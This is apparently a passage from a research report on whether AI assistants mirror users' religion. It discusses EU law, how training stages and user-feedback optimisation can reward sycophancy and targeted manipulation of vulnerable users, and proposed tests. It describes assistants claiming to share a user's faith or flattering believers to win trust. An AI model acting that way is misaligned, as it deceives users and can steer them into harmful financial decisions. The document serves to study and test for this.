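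An older rule applies to businesses that want a model to pose as a believer to make sales. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. But businesses may also give a model a persona, and it is unclear how religious that persona may be. Anthropic's constitution lets a business give Claude another name and personality, though Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That rule doesn't address whether Claude may claim to be a believer, so a persona called Brother Yusuf could admit to being software and still talk as though it kept the fast.

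Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the 2025 Model Spec or in Claude's constitution, and suspect that models' handling of it is an unintended result of training. Wingate would accept a policy he disagreed with, as long as the company wrote it down. Without settling any theological questions, OpenAI and Anthropic could state whether a model should return a religious greeting, whether it may offer to pray, and whether a stored note about someone's religion should affect answers about money.

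People make some 70 million religion-related requests a week, so religion is a situation OpenAI can foresee. The company also wrote in March 2026 that people need "clearer expectations" of how AI systems are supposed to behave, and gave this as a reason for having a Model Spec. Both points weaken a reply OpenAI might make, that no document can cover everything, although *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* does explain that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

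### Whether European law reaches it

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

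Suppose the saver lives in Dublin, has €10,000, and buys the fund because her bank's chatbot said, on the bank's instructions, that it was a believer too. The technique probably qualifies as "purposefully" deceptive under the Act, because the statement is deceptive and the bank arranged it. Purpose would be harder to establish if the model had learned to make such statements in training without anyone asking for it. According to the Act's preamble, though, nobody needs to have intended the harm.

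Her lawyer would then have to show that the profession of faith changed her decision. She might have bought the fund anyway because it was the first one on the screen, and no experiment has yet measured how much such a claim influences buyers.

The harm is also uncertain. The preamble refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and allows for harm that builds up over time. If the investments grew by 5% a year before fees, she would have about €18,800 after 20 years with a 1.8% fee and about €25,100 with a 0.3% fee. A difference of €6,300 matters to someone with €10,000, but a court might not call it significant harm. She might be most upset about having earned interest for 20 years against her religion, and the preamble doesn't mention that kind of injury.

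The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and its preamble gives religious minorities as an example. A Muslim in Dublin might therefore have a claim that a Catholic there would not, though she would still have to prove significant harm. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI wouldn't help her, because she would already know this.

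Ordinary consumer law may be more useful. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false statements that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't, including statements about a trader's attributes or affiliations. It doesn't require significant harm, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's supposed religion counts as an attribute of the bank. The directive applies only when somebody is selling something. An assistant that tells a widower "we believers know she is at peace" and sells him nothing would probably fall outside both laws.

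## Which training signals reward mirroring

A bank's chatbot could begin telling customers "I'm a believer too" even if no one at the bank or the developer intended it. Developers train a model in several stages, and each could teach religious mirroring for a different reason. Most of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy, which usually measures agreement with a user's opinions, so it is better evidence of how training could reward religious mirroring than of how strongly it does.

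### Copying how people talk

In the first stage of training, a base model learns to predict text. People in that text constantly adapt to each other. They answer "as-salamu alaykum" with "wa alaykum as-salam", and when someone asks a Catholic forum about annulment, the people who reply write "we" to mean Catholics. A model that predicts such text well has to reproduce these patterns, even if nobody later rewards it for doing so.

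In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to finished assistants. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the sentence shifted the model towards B. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who usually gets things wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two added sentences, the same one had the larger effect before and after the later training.

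Merely mentioning an answer without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") made the model more likely to give that answer, with at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Religious vocabulary may get into replies in a similar way, because a question containing the word "Muslim" resembles texts that also contain *riba* and *barakah*. This would be a kind of mirroring that doesn't require training the model to please people. The experiment can't confirm this, since it measured which letter the model chose, not how it worded its replies.

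### Doing as the user says

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example conversations where an assistant does what people ask. Yao and colleagues found that a second kind of sycophancy appears at this stage. After a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training changed its answers more often, and the finished assistants changed more than half of the answers they had been least confident in.

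The sycophantic behaviour was already present before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models, but each further stage increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Raters are therefore not responsible for all of an assistant's sycophancy.

A model that has learned to go along with users could also mirror their religion. It might treat "as a Muslim, should I buy this fund?" as a request for a Muslim answer, sometimes correctly. The chatbots that wrote emails for Khan and colleagues seem to have interpreted a single word about religion this way. An operator that tells a model to sound devout also wants it to obey, whether or not raters would like the result.

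### How preference training multiplies a small preference

In preference training, the developer collects comparisons between answers and uses them to build a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

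The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard formula for the result is:

trained probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. With a large β the assistant stays close to the original model, and with a small β the reward dominates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (They define β the other way up, so a β of 0.25 here is 4 in their notation.)

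Suppose a Muslim user asks about a savings fund, and the original model mirrors her religion by adding a blessing in 10% of its replies. Suppose also that raters prefer a reply with the blessing to an otherwise identical one without it 62% of the time. By the first formula, this gives a reward gap of about 0.5. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a mirrored reply by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so the trained model mirrors her religion in about 45% of its replies.

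The table repeats the calculation for other preferences and penalties, with reward gaps rounded to one decimal place. The original rate is always 10%.

| How often raters prefer the mirrored reply | Mirroring after training, β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 12% | 20% | 45% |
| 62% | 15% | 45% | 94% |

If the penalty is weak enough, a slight preference for mirroring among raters can make the model do it regularly, and a slight dislike can nearly eliminate it.

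The illustration assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best solution the formula allows. Shapira and colleagues make the same assumptions and warn that real training, with limited data and computing power, may depart from them. The illustration also assumes that a blessing adds the same reward to every reply, but raters might like one in an answer about grief and find it silly in an answer about fees.

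The formula can only multiply the original model's existing rate of mirroring. If that model writes "we Muslims" in one reply in 1,000, the same reward gap raises the rate to about seven in 1,000. So the human-written text matters even if preference training causes most of the mirroring, because that text determines the starting rate.

### What raters reward

The classic evidence that raters like agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic collected for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and the researchers estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors.

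However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. If religious mirroring had an effect that large, raters would prefer the mirrored reply 56% of the time. With the other numbers in the illustration unchanged, mirroring would then rise from 10% to about 23%. Reaching 45% requires a stronger preference than any Sharma and colleagues found.

One feature in the study was how well an answer matched the user's writing style, which is closer to mirroring religious language than agreeing with the user is. But the study defined style by level of detail, word choice and structure, so a terse answer to a terse question would count as a match just as returning a religious greeting would.

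*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, has since weakened the case against raters. It examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and separated agreement that the user's claim deserved from inappropriate agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The last column counts only inappropriate agreement.

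| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | All agreement | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters preferred agreement, but often most strongly when the user was right. This preference also varied widely between datasets. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer could therefore train a model to be more or less sycophantic depending on which raters it asks and how it asks them.

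The closest data on religion come from American raters in Community Alignment, who compared answers to moral claims grounded in faith or values. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 17% of 138 comparisons and the less agreeable one in 18%, and the rest were ties. These results show no preference for agreement, but they come from only about 46 choices among four answers, and the category mixes religious claims with secular moral ones. The researchers also scored agreement rather than religious language.

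Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The effect on religious mirroring could also vary by question, for example between questions about prayer and questions about pensions.

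It may also matter whether raters share the user's religion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. This seems even more plausible for in-group language. The phrase "we Muslims" might win over a Muslim who is rating replies to her own question, but it doesn't include a Hindu who is rating replies to a Muslim, and he may at most think that it suits the user.

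### Judges that reward support

Developers also use AI models to judge answers, and a judge's instructions can encourage sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided awkward corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

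The researchers trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that stressed these values and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers and the second in 36.9%. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, about six points. But copies trained with neutral instructions did so in 37.9% of answers, so stressing these values added only two points, even though the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Among twenty values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

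An instruction to "respect the user's faith" could go wrong in the same way. A judge applying it might reward an accurate explanation of *riba*, or might reward blessings and penalise an unwelcome remark about the management fee.

### Thumbs up from the people who like it

Ordinary users rate replies that the assistant wrote to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what could happen if a developer trained a model on these ratings. They used Llama 3 8B, and another model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down.

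In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs. Most of them rewarded sensible advice. A minority, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage them, while still behaving properly with everybody else. The harmful models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy than they had before this training.

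The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give similar feedback. That is a modest assumption for religious mirroring, since some believers would surely give a blessing a thumbs up. A greeting or a stored note about Ramadan is also a clearer cue than a hint that someone is gullible.

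In the standard formula, the reward depends on the request as well as the answer. An answer that mirrors the user's religion could score 0.5 higher than one that doesn't when a Muslim opens with an Arabic greeting, but no higher when the user is Catholic. The model would then mirror the first group much more than the second, although nobody at the company had decided that it should. The average amount of mirroring across all users might hardly change.

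The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that sycophancy can reach a very large number of users. OpenAI withdrew the update because it made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had given too much weight in training to short-term preference signals, which capture what people like at first reading. A saver who asks a chatbot for investment advice knows immediately whether she enjoyed the blessing in its reply, but may not learn for 20 years whether the fund it recommended was a good one. Immediate ratings can therefore reward the blessing more reliably than good advice.

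The episode is good evidence that a company can go too far when it trains a model on what users like, but it isn't evidence that the update made ChatGPT more pious with believers.

Developers could also reward a model for keeping people in conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that higher engagement serves a developer's commercial interests. If lonely believers talked longer to an assistant that sounded like someone from their congregation, training on engagement could teach the model to mirror them even if they never rated a reply.

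### What a stored profile adds

A memory profile gives the model cues about the user's identity, and earlier training may have taught the model to respond to them. The profile isn't itself a training signal, because it doesn't change the model. Jain and colleagues found that profiles made some models more agreeable, but suspected that the accompanying instruction to personalise was responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether it matters whose profile the model sees.

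In one study, 14 models received 3,298 messages written for invented users, each message pressing the model to accept a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points when the user's own profile came directly before the message, but hardly changed with somebody else's profile. All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

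This counts against the idea that any profile makes a model agreeable. But the researchers designed each message to exploit something about its user, such as professional expertise or political identity, so the matching profile was always relevant, which a real one often isn't. Religion was one of many details in the profiles, and the researchers didn't vary it separately, so its share of the 7.0 points is unknown.

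Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personal details about users made nine models more emotionally validating overall, but that the effect on deference depended on the model's role. The models questioned the user's assumptions more when they gave personal advice, but became more open to the user's position when they debated as the user's peers. The invented users had no stated religion. Still, an assistant that writes "we believers" presents itself as a peer, and the phrase could make the model more compliant as well as making the user more trusting.

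### The ratings that record religion

PRISM is the obvious dataset for checking whether people prefer in-group language, because it links ratings of AI answers to the rater's religion. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Participants wrote their own messages, so they were rating replies addressed to them.

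Nobody appears to have used PRISM for this purpose. Kirk and colleagues used religion to predict which topics people would raise. Later researchers have mostly grouped the raters in other ways. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compares people born in different regions. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a model of the ratings based on ethnicity, age, gender and country, but not religion.

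The data may not be sufficient to answer the question anyway. The participants included 487 Christians but only 42 Jews and 31 Muslims. At the average of just over five conversations each, the Muslims would have had about 165, many of them on subjects unrelated to Islam. The models weren't personalised, so a participant's religion could affect their replies only if it came up in the conversation. Their instructions also limited answers to 50 words, which left little room for blessings. A strong preference might be detectable among the Christians if the models used enough Christian language for them to rate.

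Individual ratings are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same reply scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers looked specifically for such cases, so the number doesn't show how common they are. But if someone scores a reply at 40 and later at 70, we can't learn much from their ratings about the value of adding a single "inshallah".

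### Raters who object to a machine's faith

Preference training could also discourage mirroring. A rater who reads "I'm a believer too" may think it false, or even offensive, and choose the other reply. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a participant reviewing AI answers objected that an AI can't "remember" things as a human can, and called the implication "unsettling". An AI's claim to keep a religious fast seems at least as open to that objection. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations with AI companions, claims about relationships were associated with lower likability and trust. Claiming a religion is different but similarly presumptuous. Black participants in Basoah's experiment also relied slightly less on an agent that used their dialect.

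When Anthropic retrained Claude on relationship advice, the AI judge applied a constitution that forbids even white lies. A judge that followed the same document would probably also mark down a false claim to share a user's faith.

Kirk and colleagues, however, found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered a reply's score. Raters may dislike both a machine that claims to be human and one that keeps reminding them it isn't. If so, training would favour replies that sound human without saying anything plainly false, and a returned greeting fits that description.

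If raters disapprove of false claims, training might therefore remove those claims but leave the rest of the mirroring. Suppose that 9% of the original model's replies contain a blessing, 1% claim to share the user's faith, and 90% are plain. Raters prefer the blessing to a plain reply 62% of the time, but reject the false claim 99% of the time. With β at 0.25, the formula gives an assistant that practically never claims a faith but adds blessings to just over 40% of its replies, even though the reward gap averaged over all the original model's mirrored replies is very slightly negative.

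Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the effect of strong training depends heavily on the highest-scoring replies, so an average across all replies can predict the wrong direction of change. A company that checked only for false statements would find that its assistant had improved.

### Data that would decide it

The missing evidence is a comparison of replies that give the same advice in different registers. One reply would be plain, one would be warm but secular, one would return a religious greeting, and one would claim to share the user's religion. Raters who share that religion, follow another or have none would choose between the replies, both for their own questions and for other people's. Some raters would see the same pair twice, to measure their consistency.

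This wouldn't require an enormous study. If the true preference were 62%, about 135 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split at the conventional 5% significance level. A preference of 56%, the largest that Sharma and colleagues' results suggest, would need about 540. Each religion and each pair of versions would need that many comparisons, so 31 Muslims making one comparison each would be far too few.

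Researchers could also search existing preference data for religious claims. They could start with *From Pixels to Personas* (2024), whose labelling instructions classify a machine's claim to have "religious beliefs" as presenting itself as human. The same label covers claims to have feelings, opinions or a family, so researchers would have to separate out the religious ones.

A quicker test would be to give the same sets of replies to public reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did for factual mistakes. If the models consistently scored a sentence with "we Muslims" above an otherwise identical one without it, that would show a training signal in favour of membership claims, whatever the raters say they want. The test wouldn't show what commercial assistants learn from their users. For that, a company would have to compare the thumbs-up rates of mirrored and plain replies in its own records,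 separately for users who had mentioned a religion and those who hadn't.

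## How to test for it

The most direct way to test whether an assistant mirrors its users' religion is to pose as users of different faiths and compare the replies. No published test seems to do this in full, but researchers studying sycophancy, bias and religious advice have built many of the parts. The rest of the design below is a proposal.

### The closest published test

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether advice from five models fits the user's own religion. Its 555 dilemmas cover seven religious traditions and secular philosophy. In one, a new employee's weekly client call clashes with Friday prayers, and he has decided to pray alone at his desk. Each dilemma comes in three versions: one that doesn't mention the user's faith, one with a single line identifying the user as a practising believer "who wants to live by their faith", and one that gives the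 model a page of guidance from the tradition. After the first answer, the user pushes back once, for example by asking for practical advice without the religion. Two AI judges score the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse).

For Catholics and Sunni Muslims, the average score after the pushback was −0.03 when the faith went unmentioned, 0.40 with the single line and 0.71 with the guidance. One sentence about a user's religion can therefore change the substance of advice a great deal. But the judges treat every step towards the tradition's answer as an improvement. They also score only the advice, not what the model claims to be, so a model that wrote "as a fellow Catholic, I'd keep the vow" could earn full marks.

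A test of mirroring should include users who withdraw an identity cue, and check that the religious language then stops. In one conversation, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a dying father, and both siblings favour assisted death. A judge scored GPT-5.6 Terra's first answer at +1. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside ("Pretend I never mentioned the rosary"), the model switched to secular medical ethics, and the score fell to −1. Kadous and colleagues regard this as giving in, but a test of mirroring would need a different rule here, because the user had asked for the switch. A model that kept quoting the Catechism would have been pressing a religion on someone who wanted a rest from it.

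### Writing the conversations

The test starts with about 70 ordinary requests. Religion should matter to some, such as choosing a fund or planning a funeral, and make no difference to others, such as buying a laptop. Before any model receives a request, advisers from each faith write down which religious facts a good answer would include, and for the laptop that list would be empty.

The tester then sends each request as a Muslim, a Catholic, a Baptist, a Hindu, a Jew, an atheist and someone who doesn't mention religion. Broad labels such as "Protestant" cause problems. Kadous and colleagues first wrote a single set of dilemmas for Protestants, with one page of guidance for six families of denominations. Average scores ranged from 0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas to 0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they had measured which denomination the guidance resembled, and they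 dropped the set.

An identity-swap test also needs a control for trivial changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. The model also changed 14.1% of its answers when the researchers only reworded a sentence, so the first figure is not evidence of gender bias by itself. When they applied this control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method did detect gender bias in how models guess people's occupations, so the control doesn't hide every real effect.

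One control would reword the request but keep the user's stated religion. Another would replace "I'm a Muslim" with an irrelevant detail such as "I'm a keen cyclist". If the assistant mentions cycling in pension advice as often as it mentions Islam, it probably dwells on any personal detail the user gives.

Different cues to the same identity can produce different results, so a plain statement, a greeting, a name and a stored memory each need their own version of the test. Combinations of cues also need their own versions, because the effects don't just add up. When Fu and colleagues gave models both a political identity and a stated opinion, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts each produced alone.

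Only the user's stated religion should differ between the test messages. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models were 24 percentage points more sycophantic when users stated something than when they asked about it. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty. If the Muslim user asks whether a fund is any good and the Catholic user says that it is, any difference in the replies may come from the phrasing rather than the religion.

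The test also needs conversations with several turns. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user who sent five messages and reacted to each reply. Of the sycophantic failures they identified, 94% came after the assistant's first reply. But if the assistant writes "alhamdulillah", a simulated Muslim will probably reply with similar phrases, which gives the assistant more to mirror. This happens in real conversations too, but it means the simulated Muslim and Catholic no longer send the same messages. The proposed test would therefore fix the user's messages in advance in half of the conversations and let the simulated user improvise in the rest.

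### Five separate scores

No published test scores all five of the following things.

| Score | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant religious facts | "A third of this fund earns interest" | A proverb about thrift |
| Religious register | A blessing the user did nothing to invite | The word "interest" |
| Assumed opinions | "You won't want a conventional bank" | "Some Muslims avoid conventional banks" |
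| Membership claims | "We Muslims", "I'll pray for you" | "Muslims believe" |
| Change in substance | Leaving out ordinary index funds without saying why | Leaving out a fund because it holds bonds, and saying so |

A returned greeting should have its own tally, separate from phrases that the assistant introduces.

Change in substance is the hardest to score, because a grader who reads "barakah" will guess the user's religion and may judge the advice differently. A second model can first strip out the greetings, blessings and membership claims, so that a grader who doesn't know the user's religion can record what the reply recommends and how strongly. If the model advises the Catholic to buy the fund and the Muslim not to, the researchers check whether a fact on the advisers' list explains the difference.

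Pulipaka and colleagues use a similar procedure for sycophancy. Their AI judge finds the sentence that most favours the user and checks whether the reply's recommendation still holds without it. If it does, the failure is mild; otherwise, it is more serious.

Adding the scores together would hide the difference the test is meant to detect. A reply that mentions *riba* and returns a greeting would get the same total as one that says "we Muslims" and adds a blessing.

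### Courtesy or trust-seeking

An assistant that often uses religious language may be doing so to win trust or just to be polite. The proposed test separates these by varying whether the user discloses a religion and whether the request calls for a recommendation. For example, "Which of these two funds should I buy?" calls for a recommendation, while "How do these two funds differ?" calls for an explanation.

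The table gives invented figures for three assistants. Each is the percentage of replies that contain religious register the user did nothing to invite.

| Assistant | Religion unknown, explaining | Religion unknown, recommending | Religion known, explaining | Religion known, recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 1% | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Pious with everybody | 1% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Trust-seeking | 1% | 1% | 10% | 15% |

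The interaction is how much religious language increases when the assistant recommends something to a user whose religion it knows, minus the increase when it doesn't know the religion. For the trust-seeking assistant this is (15 − 10) − (1 − 1), or 5 points. For the assistant that is pious with everybody it is (15 − 10) − (6 − 1), or zero, because that assistant uses more religious language whenever it recommends something, whether or not it knows the user's religion. The courteous assistant uses by far the most religious language, but no more of it when it makes a recommendation.

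Subtraction can mislead when the starting rates are very different. If recommending raised the rate from 1% to 2% for unknown users and from 10% to 20% for known believers, the interaction would be 9 points, even though the rate doubled in both groups. Researchers should report the ratios as well.

A positive interaction is a warning sign, not proof. People wish each other well before big decisions, and "may Allah put barakah in it" could be the religious version of "good luck". The test should therefore also count secular good wishes to atheists. If those rise by about as much before a big decision, the assistant is probably just being warm.

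In a stronger version of the test, an operator would instruct the assistant to recommend a particular fund, which would be good value in half of the conversations and poor value in the other half. If the assistant used more blessings when the fund was poor value, politeness alone would not easily explain the difference.

### How many conversations it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the 5% significance level, the test needs about 680 conversations per condition:

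conversations per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

Testing the interaction takes slightly more conversations, because the two rates for unknown users are also estimates. With those rates at 1%, the test takes about 745 conversations in each of the four conditions. It would take about 1,250 per condition if the rates were 10%.

A test covering five faiths and four kinds of cue has 20 combinations. Each needs an explaining condition and a recommending condition, and all 20 can share the same two conditions with no stated religion. With 745 conversations in each of these 42 conditions, the test needs about 31,000 conversations for one assistant. Kadous and colleagues collected 49,950 across their five models, so this is expensive but feasible. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if the assistant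 never sought trust this way, so the researchers should set a stricter threshold.

These numbers are right only if the conversations are independent. Ten replies to each of 68 requests also make 680, but replies to the same request resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, the 680 replies give only about as much precision as 360 independent ones. Using the same requests in every condition recovers some of the lost precision, and adding new requests is better than repeating the old ones many times.

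### Checking the grader with raters from each faith

People can't feasibly read 31,000 conversations, so an AI model would have to do most of the grading. The choice of model greatly affects the results. Pulipaka and colleagues reran 400 questions from SycEval, an older test of whether a model changes a factual answer when a user challenges it. GPT-4o graded 93 of the answers as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers and found 40.

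People have to check the grader, and research on offensive language suggests that they should belong to the faith in question. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated posts about eight groups, including Muslims and Jews. Half of each post's raters belonged to the group it was about. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Sometimes outsiders missed harm that insiders recognised, and sometimes they saw harm that insiders didn't. The two errors were fairly balanced for posts about Muslims, but the second was more common for posts about Jews. In *STAR* (2024), insiders judged that 45% of dialogues broke the rules on hate speech or stereotypes, compared with 30% for outsiders.

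Religious phrases aren't insults, so those percentages don't apply here, but both errors seem likely. A secular rater could easily overlook "in this season of your life", which many evangelicals would recognise as church talk. The same rater might mark "God forbid" as a sign of faith when it is only an idiom. AI graders may have similar gaps. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) found in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* that GPT-3's ability to identify coded political phrases varied widely with the type of phrase and the group it targeted. GPT-3 is obsolete, but a current grader could still recognise Catholic phrases more reliably than Sikh ones.

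A grader can also misjudge what a response implies, even when it recognises every word. In Israelsen and colleagues' study of conversion advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro often told users that their old and new religions were compatible. Human raters took this as strong encouragement to convert, because the user would gain new beliefs. GPT 5.4, the AI grader, tended to take it as discouragement, because the user would keep the old ones.

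One rater per faith is too few, because raters can disagree widely. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators rated Arabic answers for cultural appropriateness on a five-point scale. One prompt asked for a story in which a woman splits an inheritance equally with her baby brother. One annotator gave all six models' stories a 5, and two others gave them a 1 because the stories praised a division that contradicts Islamic inheritance law. The strictest annotators averaged between 1.0 and 2.1, and the most lenient between 4.0 and 4.3. A reasonable minimum might be five raters per faith, from more than one branch of it. For Islam, they should judge separately whether the reply states that the speaker is Muslim and whether they would take the speaker for a Muslim.

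The raters' labels can then correct the grader's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of other replies it correctly leaves alone):

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

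Suppose an assistant makes membership claims in 10% of its replies to Muslims and 10% of its replies to Baptists, but the grader is worse at spotting the Baptist ones.

| | Replies to Muslims | Replies to Baptists |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of membership claims | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Rate the grader reports | 13.5% | 5.9% |

Without the correction, the assistant appears to mirror Muslims more than twice as much as Baptists. The formula brings both figures back to 10%, but only if the researchers measured the grader's errors separately for each faith. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing one set of error rates in several contexts is justified only if the rates are the same in all of them.

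This takes a fair amount of human work. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the AI grader has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, narrowing the uncertainty interval to ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels, however many replies the AI grades. Membership claims may also be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. The researchers might then have to write some themselves, and a grader could find those easier or harder to spot than real ones.

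### Whether users follow wrong advice

Testing a model's output can't show whether religious language makes people trust it too much. The proposed trial would give believers the same advice in different styles and measure how they act on it. Basoah and colleagues measured how much participants relied on an agent that used their dialect, but nobody seems to have run a similar study with religious language.

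Participants of one faith would each invest an imaginary £10,000 with an assistant's help and earn a real bonus that depends on their choices. The assistant would be plain, warm but secular, religious in its greetings and blessings, or would claim to be "a believer too". The trial needs some rounds in which it recommends the better fund and others in which it recommends a worse one, with a high fee visible to anyone who checks. With the plain assistant, people might, for example, follow 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad.

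- If the membership claim raises these to 80% and 40%, it makes people more trusting without making them better at telling good advice from bad.
- If it raises only the first figure, it may be helping them to pay attention, as a speaker from their own university did for the students in Mackie's experiment.

Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often participants follow bad advice takes about 355 participants per voice, if each makes one such decision. The researchers should ask about trust separately, since the stated impressions of Basoah's participants poorly predicted how they relied on agents. Before the final round, the researchers could also tell participants that the assistant would have professed a different faith to someone else, and see who changes their mind. Afterwards, they should tell all participants which advice was deliberately wrong.

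An AI assistant set up for a lab study has no history with the participant. Jain and colleagues suggest that the most realistic estimates may come from having people try test prompts in their own chat windows, where the model already has their saved memories and past conversations. This method would suit a study of how often mirroring happens, but would be a poor choice for a study that plants bad financial advice.

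### Looking inside the model

If an assistant leaves index funds out of a Muslim user's list of investment options without saying so, a grader will find no religious words in the answer. The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, might still show that the user's identity affected the answer.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models matched conversations with and without cues to the user's race, gender or age. They used 50 pairs for each of nine identities, and every conversation ended with a request for five films. They then compared the activations within each pair at the network layers that carried the cue's effect. Where the activations differed more, the recommendations generally did too. The highest of dozens of correlations was 0.87, but several of those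 for adults and adolescents were close to zero. The correlations were weak mainly where the cue hadn't changed the recommendations much.

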